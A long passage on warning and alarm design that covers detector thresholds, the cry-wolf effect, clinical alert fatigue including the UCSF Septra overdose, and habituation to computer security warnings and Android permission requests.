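With one dangerous case in 1,000, the first fraction is 999. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the detector should warn only when the reading is at least 999 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the reading only has to be more likely in a dangerous case than in a safe one. The detector in the example has its threshold at this point, halfway between the two curves. The table shows the same sensor's results at different thresholds for 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

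| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Dangers caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 80 | 7 | 92% |
| 100 times | 97 | 239 | 29% |
| About 1,000 times | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 99.8 | 3,352 | 3% |

A designer who fears only misses in effect treats false alarms as harmless. This makes the right-hand side of the formula zero, so any reading justifies a warning. Few designers go that far, but the last row shows the result of moving in that direction, which is less than one extra danger caught and more than 2,300 extra false alarms.

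Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this kind of analysis to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Cheap, reliable radar had made collision warnings possible, but practical limits on sensors still ruled out perfect detection. Because drivers rarely come close to a collision, most warnings from a system that hardly ever misses one will be false.

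The designer's fear of missing a disaster is understandable, because people will blame the alarm if it does, whereas each false alarm takes only a few seconds of a user's time. But in the formula, a danger counts as averted once the detector has warned of it. In practice, someone has to respond to the warning, and whether they do depends on whether earlier warnings proved true.

### Crying wolf

Researchers call the loss of response after false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told people that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, their heart rate and skin conductivity showed a weaker fear reaction. The effect was greater when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable and when the new threat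 resembled the old one. Explaining why the shock had been cancelled did not restore the warning's credibility.

People who feel less fear don't necessarily act less, so in some experiments Breznitz also gave people a way to protect themselves. Three warnings over three minutes led up to the shock, and people could act at any time during them. Most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. This suggests that people may decide at the start whether to believe an alarm, and that later, more urgent warnings will not always change their minds.

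In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

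Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds of alarm. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Even when only 25% are true, responding to all of them is still best if missing a danger is more than three times as bad as responding needlessly.

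*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match their choices to the odds even when they have money at stake and there is no pattern to find. When told about the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of the people who matched in its experiments agreed that it was better. The paper concludes that matching is an intuitive response that people can override by thinking, but often don't. Someone busy with another task when an alarm sounds has little opportunity to think.

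If people match their response rate to the share of warnings that are true, a more cautious detector can protect them less. With a threshold that catches 99 of 100 dangers, they would respond to 9% of warnings and so to about nine of the dangers. With one that catches only 80, they would respond to 92% of warnings and so to about 74 dangers. This assumes that people choose at random which warnings to answer. People who can check the warnings will do better even if they respond just as often, so a response rate, like an approval rate, means little by itself.

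People also stop responding for reasons other than distrust. Computer users can stop noticing a warning just because they have seen it so often, and hospital clinicians override many alerts that are accurate but irrelevant to the patient.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent. In the example, the detector stays silent in 98,902 cases and is wrong in only one of them, so people have almost no reason to doubt its silence, even though they have good reason to doubt its warnings.

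Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, separated these two kinds of trust in the early 2000s. *Compliance* means acting when the system warns, and *reliance on silence* means not checking when it doesn't. Ideally, compliance should depend only on how often warnings are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silences are right. False alarms should then make people slower to answer alarms, but no more likely to check the gauges when there is no alarm. Misses should make people check the gauges more often without slowing their response to alarms.

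Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that made 32 errors each, so they were right in 60% of trials. One made only false alarms and the other made only misses, and the experimenters told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

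| | Average response to a true alarm | Accuracy at detecting faults (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alarm with misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Alarm with false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| No alarm | 0.91 seconds (same trials) | 3.03 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. False alarms did, though mostly the students responded more slowly rather than ignoring the alarm. They still reported a fault after 93% of true alarms, but also after 35% of false ones. Surprisingly, students who got false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect alarm even before any alarm had sounded, although silence always meant there was no fault. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both kinds of trust, while misses damage only reliance on silence.

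The researchers suggested that so many alarms may have distracted the students, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower people's trust in the whole system. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, since one sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start. But preparation should have made them faster, and they were slower. The experiment was also small, with eight students per group, and few real alarms go off this often.

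Eye movements provide similar evidence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had pilots fly a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms made them look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to make the errors equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3 after a red or green signal told them whether to expect one. Both signals were equally visible, and students learned after every grid whether they had been right. The reliability of the green signal still did not affect how far they followed the red one. But when the red signal was right only 75% of the time, they gave the green signal no weight, even though it was right 90% of the time. They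 did use the green signal when the red one was right 95% of the time.

This counts against the idea that false alarms do more damage only because people notice them more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to trust its silence. They also cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while only a larger fall in the accuracy of warnings reduced compliance. False alarms therefore seem to have a wider effect than misses, though not always a stronger one.

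### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon asked how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor harmed, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Designers have often treated 70% as a minimum standard.

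The crossover estimate is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA, repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They found a similar crossover at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. An aid did harm in only two of their 12 studies. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the joystick and the gauge. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossover.

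The other studies include some exceptions. In one visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations. Its participants had no other task, whereas those in the two studies that found harm were also steering or flying. An unreliable aid may therefore do the most harm to people who are too busy to check it, who are also the people most likely to be given one.

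A bigger problem is that "reliability" means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including the safe cases in which it stays silent. When one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the detector from the earlier example is 99% reliable even though 91% of its warnings are false. A detector that never warned would be 99.9% reliable.

Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The program passed the 65% mark if they counted all the safe pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none. They would have preferred a minimum for positive predictive value, but found no reliable link between that value and performance in these studies. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning about aids in laboratory tasks where faults are common, but it is of very little use for judging an alarm for rare events.

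### When people keep responding

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts, which need no action, for US air traffic controllers handling aircraft between airports. If the laboratory results carried over directly, these controllers would often have responded slowly or not at all.

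Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for evidence that false alarms make controllers ignore true ones. They examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities and classed 47% as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, respond late or let aircraft get too close. They had often begun to deal with the conflict before the alert sounded.

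This last finding probably explains the rest. The controllers were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup, so they could quickly tell whether it was right. Bliss's students could judge an alarm only by how often the alarms had been true. A cry-wolf effect seems most likely when people depend on the alarm to learn of the danger and cannot quickly check it.

The evidence on tornado warnings is harder to reconcile with the idea that frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and compared their answers with official records. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they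 were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they had taken action.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Their analysis controlled for the tornadoes' strength and how much notice people had.

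Deaths are better evidence than people's own accounts of what they did, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model doesn't capture. The survey also covered a limited range of false-alarm rates, since on average about 87% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false. It may show only that people who have lived with many false alarms still respond to some extent, which wouldn't mean that fewer false alarms would make no difference. A person can sensibly shelter even if most warnings are false, because losing half an hour is minor compared with being killed.

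### Alarms that state their own likelihood

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the reading is just over the threshold or far beyond it. A *likelihood alarm* shows this difference, which the detector already measures, by using several levels, such as a yellow light for a possible danger and a red one for a probable danger.

Suppose the detector that gives 1,098 warnings showed red if the reading would also pass the strictest threshold in the table, and yellow otherwise. It would give 87 red warnings, of which 80 are true (92%), and 1,011 yellow ones, of which 19 are true (about 2%). People who responded to each color as often as its warnings were true would respond to about 74 of the dangers instead of nine, with the same sensor.

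Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested likelihood alarms in 1988 with people who had to track a target and judge whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to the load. In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more and did better with them at both the alarm task and a second task.

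Tests with cockpit traffic displays were less encouraging. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots complied with alerts less as false ones became more common, and alerts with three levels were no better than alerts with two. Colcombe found in a dissertation on the same problem that likelihood alerts did not make up for the harm done by a low threshold. Part of the difficulty was that auditory alerts pulled people's attention away from their other task.

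Warning levels also can't help much if the sensor is poor, because few of its readings will justify a red warning. Even with the excellent detector in the example, 19 of the 100 dangers get only a yellow warning. Someone who learns that 98% of yellow warnings are false will probably ignore them, and would then be no safer than with a strict alarm that never showed them. The yellow level is useful only if checking a warning is quick enough that people will check about 50 for each real danger they find.

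## What have hospitals learned from alerts that clinicians override?

Hospital computers show doctors and nurses enormous numbers of warnings about possible dangers, and record how they respond to many of them. When a doctor orders a drug, a *clinical decision support system* compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, takes another drug that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak for the usual dose. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) distinguishes soft alerts, which the doctor can ignore, from hard alerts, which require the doctor to do something before continuing, such as explain why they are going ahead.

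*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, defines accepting an alert as changing or cancelling the order so that the alert no longer applies, and overriding it as continuing with the order unchanged. A doctor who closes an alert without reading it has therefore overridden it, but so has one who reads that two drugs interact, decides the patient needs both and arranges extra blood tests.

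### Four alerts in five

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to alerts about drug interactions. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

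Many of the overrides were correct. The share that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Some of that variation is probably due to differences in the kinds of alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study in which hospital clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about a patient's age or kidney function were not.

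An override rate can mislead in the same way as an approval rate. If ten of 100 alerts matter, a careful doctor who accepts only those ten has an override rate of 90%. A careless one who accepts 20 at random has a lower rate, 80%, but accepts only about two of the ten that matter.

Asking doctors why they overrode an alert doesn't help much. One of the most common answers is "Will monitor", which a doctor may give because they have a careful plan or because it is the quickest way to close the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers provide little information about alert fatigue.

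Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite a study in which patients suffered adverse drug events after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the overrides caused the whole difference, about 20 inappropriate overrides would lead to one extra adverse event. Doctors would see no extra harm from the other 19, so they would have little reason to change.

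### How to tell whether people are fatigued

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in appropriate responses to warnings because there are too many of them or too few are relevant. Researchers often blame it for high override rates but seldom say how to recognise it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that researchers need to test.

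Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately during a baseline period, then looking for a substantial and lasting fall. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes of a fall, such as a busy winter. This is better than counting overrides because it distinguishes careful doctors from careless ones. It takes more work, since someone has to judge whether each response suited the patient, and only three of the 22 reviews reported such judgements.

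The proposed measure could also miss fatigue that doctors developed on earlier systems. A doctor who has spent ten years dismissing alerts may ignore a new system from the first day. Their rate of appropriate responses would start low and stay low, so the measure would show no fatigue. The measure seems best suited to new staff, or to hospitals installing alerts for the first time.

Comparing override rates for different kinds of alert can also help show whether fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues argue that a fatigued clinician would override all kinds at about the same rate. If doctors accept most allergy alerts but wrongly dismiss those about kidney function, they may have misjudged the danger or misunderstood the alert, rather than being fatigued. Explaining the danger more clearly might then do more good than cutting the number of alerts.

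### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is *overload*, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is *desensitisation*, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital can reduce overload by sending fewer useless alerts, whereas desensitisation might call for changing how an alert looks.

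One study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

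If more reminders do cause lower acceptance, sending more can reduce the total number that staff accept. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is highest at about three. Going from three reminders a visit to six would cut the number accepted by almost a third. The median in the study was 3.2, so a typical clinician was already near that number.

However, ignoring reminders may also lead to more reminders and more repeats, because a clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. The study compared clinicians with one another and could not rule this out. An experiment that varied the number of reminders at random would settle the question.

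Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine. This is fairly weak evidence against desensitisation because the clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so a new reminder may have looked like hundreds that the clinicians already ignored. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

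Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, so hiding those repeats would reduce interruptions and change almost nothing else. Repeated reminders were more useful. Clinicians accepted about one in eight after overriding the original, and a patient who refuses a vaccine in March, for example, may agree to it in October.

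Timing may also matter. Ancker's reminders generally appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else.

### Alarms at the bedside

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a hospital whose 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. It reports 187 warnings per patient per day, or one every eight minutes. That figure presumably counts only audible alerts, because 2 million a month would be about 1,000 per bed per day. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context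 Information* reports an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its intensive care units.

Finding out how many alarms are false takes a lot of work. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored the monitor signals of 461 patients so that trained nurses could later classify 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research that found between 86% and 99.5% of alarms to be false.

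Even a true alarm may not need a response. In a week of recordings from a children's intensive care unit, 68% of 2,176 alarms were false, and staff set off another 26% while handling patients or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment.

Some evidence suggests that this exposure makes staff less responsive. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent, unspecific alerts to alarm fatigue and reduced responsiveness, and some wards turned alarms off because nurses could not keep up. But wards with sicker patients have both more alarms and busier nurses, so this link doesn't prove that false alarms cause poor responses. US regulators nevertheless attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American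 hospitals, made safer alarms a national goal for 2014.

In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls asking a nurse how she would know when to be frightened for a patient. She answered, "Silence". He also describes monitors that register toothbrushing as a heart rate of 200 beats a minute. The blood pressure monitor by the bed shows no change, which would be impossible if the heart were beating that fast. A system that compared the two readings could suppress the alarm without making anyone less safe.

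### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 UCSF's children's hospital gave Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, about 39 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. He was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy and was supposed to take a single 160 mg tablet.

Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, explains how the order went wrong. A pharmacist asked the doctor to correct the dose to 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, but the system kept the unit from her earlier order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram Garcia weighed, or 38.5 tablets.

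The system showed an overdose alert to the doctor and another to the pharmacist, and both closed them. Wachter says that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Seegert (2015) adds in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one, so the alert for a 39-fold overdose looked much like one for a small discrepancy. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because the doctor had just typed the number the pharmacist had asked for, and both had good reason to think the order was now right.

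A robot then filled the order, and the tablets went to Brooke Levitt, a nurse who was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She thought Garcia might be part of a research programme. His mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all.

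He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The doctor and the pharmacist dismissed correct alerts, and the nurse then trusted a scan that approved the wrong dose. The scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, so it repeated the doctor's mistake, much as the Royal Majesty's hourly chart repeated the GPS receiver's. But it felt like a second opinion, and she set aside a doubt that might otherwise have led her to ask a colleague. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to it being "righter than we are". A screen showing the usual dose beside the ordered one would have given her independent evidence.

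UCSF has since changed the record system and its procedures. Wachter also wants hospitals to let anyone who doubts a treatment stop it without fear of punishment, which might have helped Levitt. He says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he doesn't want to go back to paper.

### Which changes worked?

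Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, removing low-value ones, filtering them by the patient's condition and sending some to pharmacists instead of doctors. Most of the evidence is about whether clinicians accept more alerts afterwards. In the table, the results for removing irrelevant alerts are cited by Ancker and colleagues, and the rest come from *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*.

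| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant alerts | Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% |
| Hiding "intermediate" drug-interaction alerts | Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9% |
| Ranking by severity, a clearer display, tailoring and adjusted screening intervals, all together | Acceptance became 4.0 times as likely when staff prescribed drugs and 1.2 times as likely when they gave them |

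The combined package had by far the largest effect, but nobody can tell which part was responsible. Some evidence for *tiering*, which means ranking alerts by severity and presenting them differently, comes from a comparison of 50,788 alerts, in which the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts. This could mean that the ranking guided doctors' attention, or only that severe alerts are more often right. Another hospital found that acceptance rose after it introduced tiers, which is better evidence that the ranking itself helps.

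Removing alerts that doctors never accept lowers the override rate even if doctors behave no differently. Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts and doctors accept 70. If it removes 500 that nobody ever accepted, doctors will still accept 70, but the override rate will fall from 93% to 86%, the same improvement as in the table. Doctors benefit from 500 fewer interruptions, but to show that fatigue has eased, the hospital would need evidence that they respond better to the remaining alerts.

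Hiding the intermediate alerts may even have reduced the number clinicians acted on. The study recorded 19,217 alerts before the change and 4,461 after it, so the number accepted fell from about 400 to about 170. Part of that fall could be due to a shorter observation period. If the periods were the same length, the hospital had about three-quarters fewer interruptions but lost more than half of the changed orders. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the lost changes would have helped a patient.

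Patient-specific information doesn't always make an alert more persuasive. In a randomised trial in primary care, some alerts displayed the patient's potassium level, and clinicians were less likely to accept those that showed levels associated with a dangerous excess. Using a patient's results to decide whether to show an alert may work better than adding more figures to it.

The evidence for sending alerts to someone else is mostly indirect. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed the idea of tailoring alerts to people's roles, for example by sending certain ones to pharmacists. In Ancker's clinics, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, so the recipient does seem to matter. But they still accepted fewer than one in 100, and a pharmacist at UCSF dismissed the overdose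 alert just as the doctor had. Sending more alerts to people who already get 160,000 a month could shift the fatigue to them without reducing it overall.

Wachter proposes removing any alert that people always dismiss, since each useless alert makes them less likely to notice the next one. This is sensible for a narrow rule, such as a warning about one harmless pair of drugs, but it could be dangerous for a broad category. If UCSF's staff had dismissed nearly every dose alert, following his proposal would have removed the one that correctly identified Garcia's overdose. The hospital would have done better to hide alerts about small discrepancies and make an order for 39 times the normal dose very hard to approve.

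Little is known about how much harm removing alerts causes. Villa Zapata and colleagues describe a hospital system that cut its drug-interaction alerts with advice from clinicians and an expert panel, but did not fully assess the effect on patient safety. A hospital could find out by keeping the removed alerts running in the background and reviewing the orders they would have flagged. But if one such order in 1,000 led to serious harm, the hospital would have to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one case.

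## Why do people click through warnings and permission requests?

Computer users dismiss warnings much as doctors do, though they often understand their warnings less well than doctors understand theirs. But people also click through requests that are easy to understand, such as one asking whether they really want to delete a file, and there the user knows better than the computer which files they need.

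### When the answer becomes part of the command

In the 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman explained why asking people to confirm a deletion prevents so few accidents. He distinguished *mistakes*, in which people form the wrong intention, from *slips*, in which they intend the right thing but do something else, such as selecting the wrong file. The request appears just after people give the command, when they are still sure they want to delete something, so they confirm without looking again at which file they selected.

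Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that a confirmation question stops catching slips if it appears every time. Someone who deletes 500 files a year and picks the wrong one twice will be right to answer yes to the confirmation question 498 times. The command and the answer soon merge into one habit, such as pressing Delete and then Enter, and people don't attend to the separate steps of a habit. Raskin preferred to let people undo the deletion.

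*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, describes experiments by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that support this argument. After people had repeatedly dismissed the same dialog in quick succession, its text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

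### How quickly attention falls

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It affects what people notice, whereas a habit is something they do. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, explains habituation with a theory from neurobiology. When a person first sees a warning, their brain forms a model of it and compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning matches, the person gives it less attention without deciding to.

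People can become habituated to warnings very quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), the decline was greater for security warnings than for images of ordinary software.

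Vance and Jenkins's team then scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days and tracked their eyes. Participants saw 260 images a day, including 40 different warnings shown four times each, and rated how severe each warning was. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The number of stops per warning fell by an estimated 0.76 between the first and fourth showings on a given day and rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of the drop. The brain scans also showed some overnight recovery, but no significant recovery by the fifth day.

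Few people see 160 warnings in half an hour, so the researchers ran a second experiment on students' own phones. For 15 weekdays, 102 students chose three apps a day from an online store and ranked them, not knowing that the researchers ran the store. Before each download, the store listed what the app could do. The researchers had told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. They had also warned students that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

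Students saw fewer than five of these lists a day. Those whose list always looked the same rejected 87% of risky apps at the start, but only 55% after three weeks. The rate fell less for students whose list kept changing its appearance. A student's odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without seeing a warning.

This is better evidence that repetition itself weakens warnings than Ancker's study of clinic reminders could provide, but it doesn't isolate habituation. Students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, so some may have decided that the warnings were false. Others may have got bored with the task. Still, in a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, so most still cared about them.

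The laboratory evidence is also less settled than the brain scans might suggest. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes how Busse and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on habituation to security warnings in 2019 but did not reproduce its results. They had added a financial incentive and used a different statistical test, so the original finding may be fragile, or people may stay more alert when they have money at stake.

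### How harmless notices weaken serious warnings

People may already be habituated to a warning they have never seen, if it looks like something they dismiss every day. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) by having 600 people online sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". For some people, a security warning replaced the box after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. For others, it appeared after the fifteenth.

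One warning asked for permission to see the person's location and looked much like the score box. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose less, from about 25% to 39%, and the increase was barely statistically significant. There was no significant increase for two messages about opening or saving a risky file, which looked quite different from the score box.

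Tiredness doesn't seem to explain this, because people responded to a picture of a yellow duck about as quickly when it appeared fifteenth as when it appeared first. But the warnings differed in content as well as appearance, and a file download may have seemed stranger than a location request to someone sorting pictures. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-scanning study. It again found that habituation carries over from ordinary notices to security warnings, and that making warnings look different or require a different response reduces the effect.

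Software companies usually want their dialogs to look consistent, because people find familiar designs easier to use. These results suggest that serious warnings should look different from other dialogs. They would no longer stand out if designers used the same distinctive look for every minor notice.

People can also accept a request they are free to refuse because it looks like one they usually have to accept. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. They were less likely to accept if the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that they had a choice. People usually have to accept a licence agreement before they can use a program, so they have had years of practice at accepting them.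 The result is more striking because users of a privacy tool presumably care more than most people about what they agree to.

### Permissions that people don't understand

Even someone who notices a request may not understand it. In 2012, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted, such as reading the user's contacts or sending text messages, before installing it. The user had to accept the whole list or give up the app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory.

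In both studies, only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, such as whether an app that can read a calendar can also change it. For one of their questions, the researchers themselves had assumed that apps needed permission to see a user's photos, but they later discovered that any app could view or edit them.

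The system had some use. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this minority could protect others by writing reviews. But the list of permissions appeared after people had chosen an app and pressed "Download", when they had little reason to reconsider.

In 2015 Android began to ask for sensitive permissions one at a time, usually when an app first needed them, and let people refuse one and keep the app. Bram Bonné and colleagues followed 157 users of the new system for six weeks in a study published in 2017. People accepted 84% of the requests. They refused 23% of requests to use the microphone, but only 10% of requests to see the calendar. One of the main things they considered was whether they expected the app to need the permission, so their answers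 depended on what the app asked for.

A request made when someone uses a feature provides context that a list of permissions can't. When someone presses "find me" on a map, it's obvious why the app needs their location. But the two studies measured different things, and Bonné's participants had to explain their decisions straight afterwards, which probably made them more careful. The phone also saves the answer, so an app that gets microphone access for a good reason may later misuse it.

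### Browser warnings that people heed

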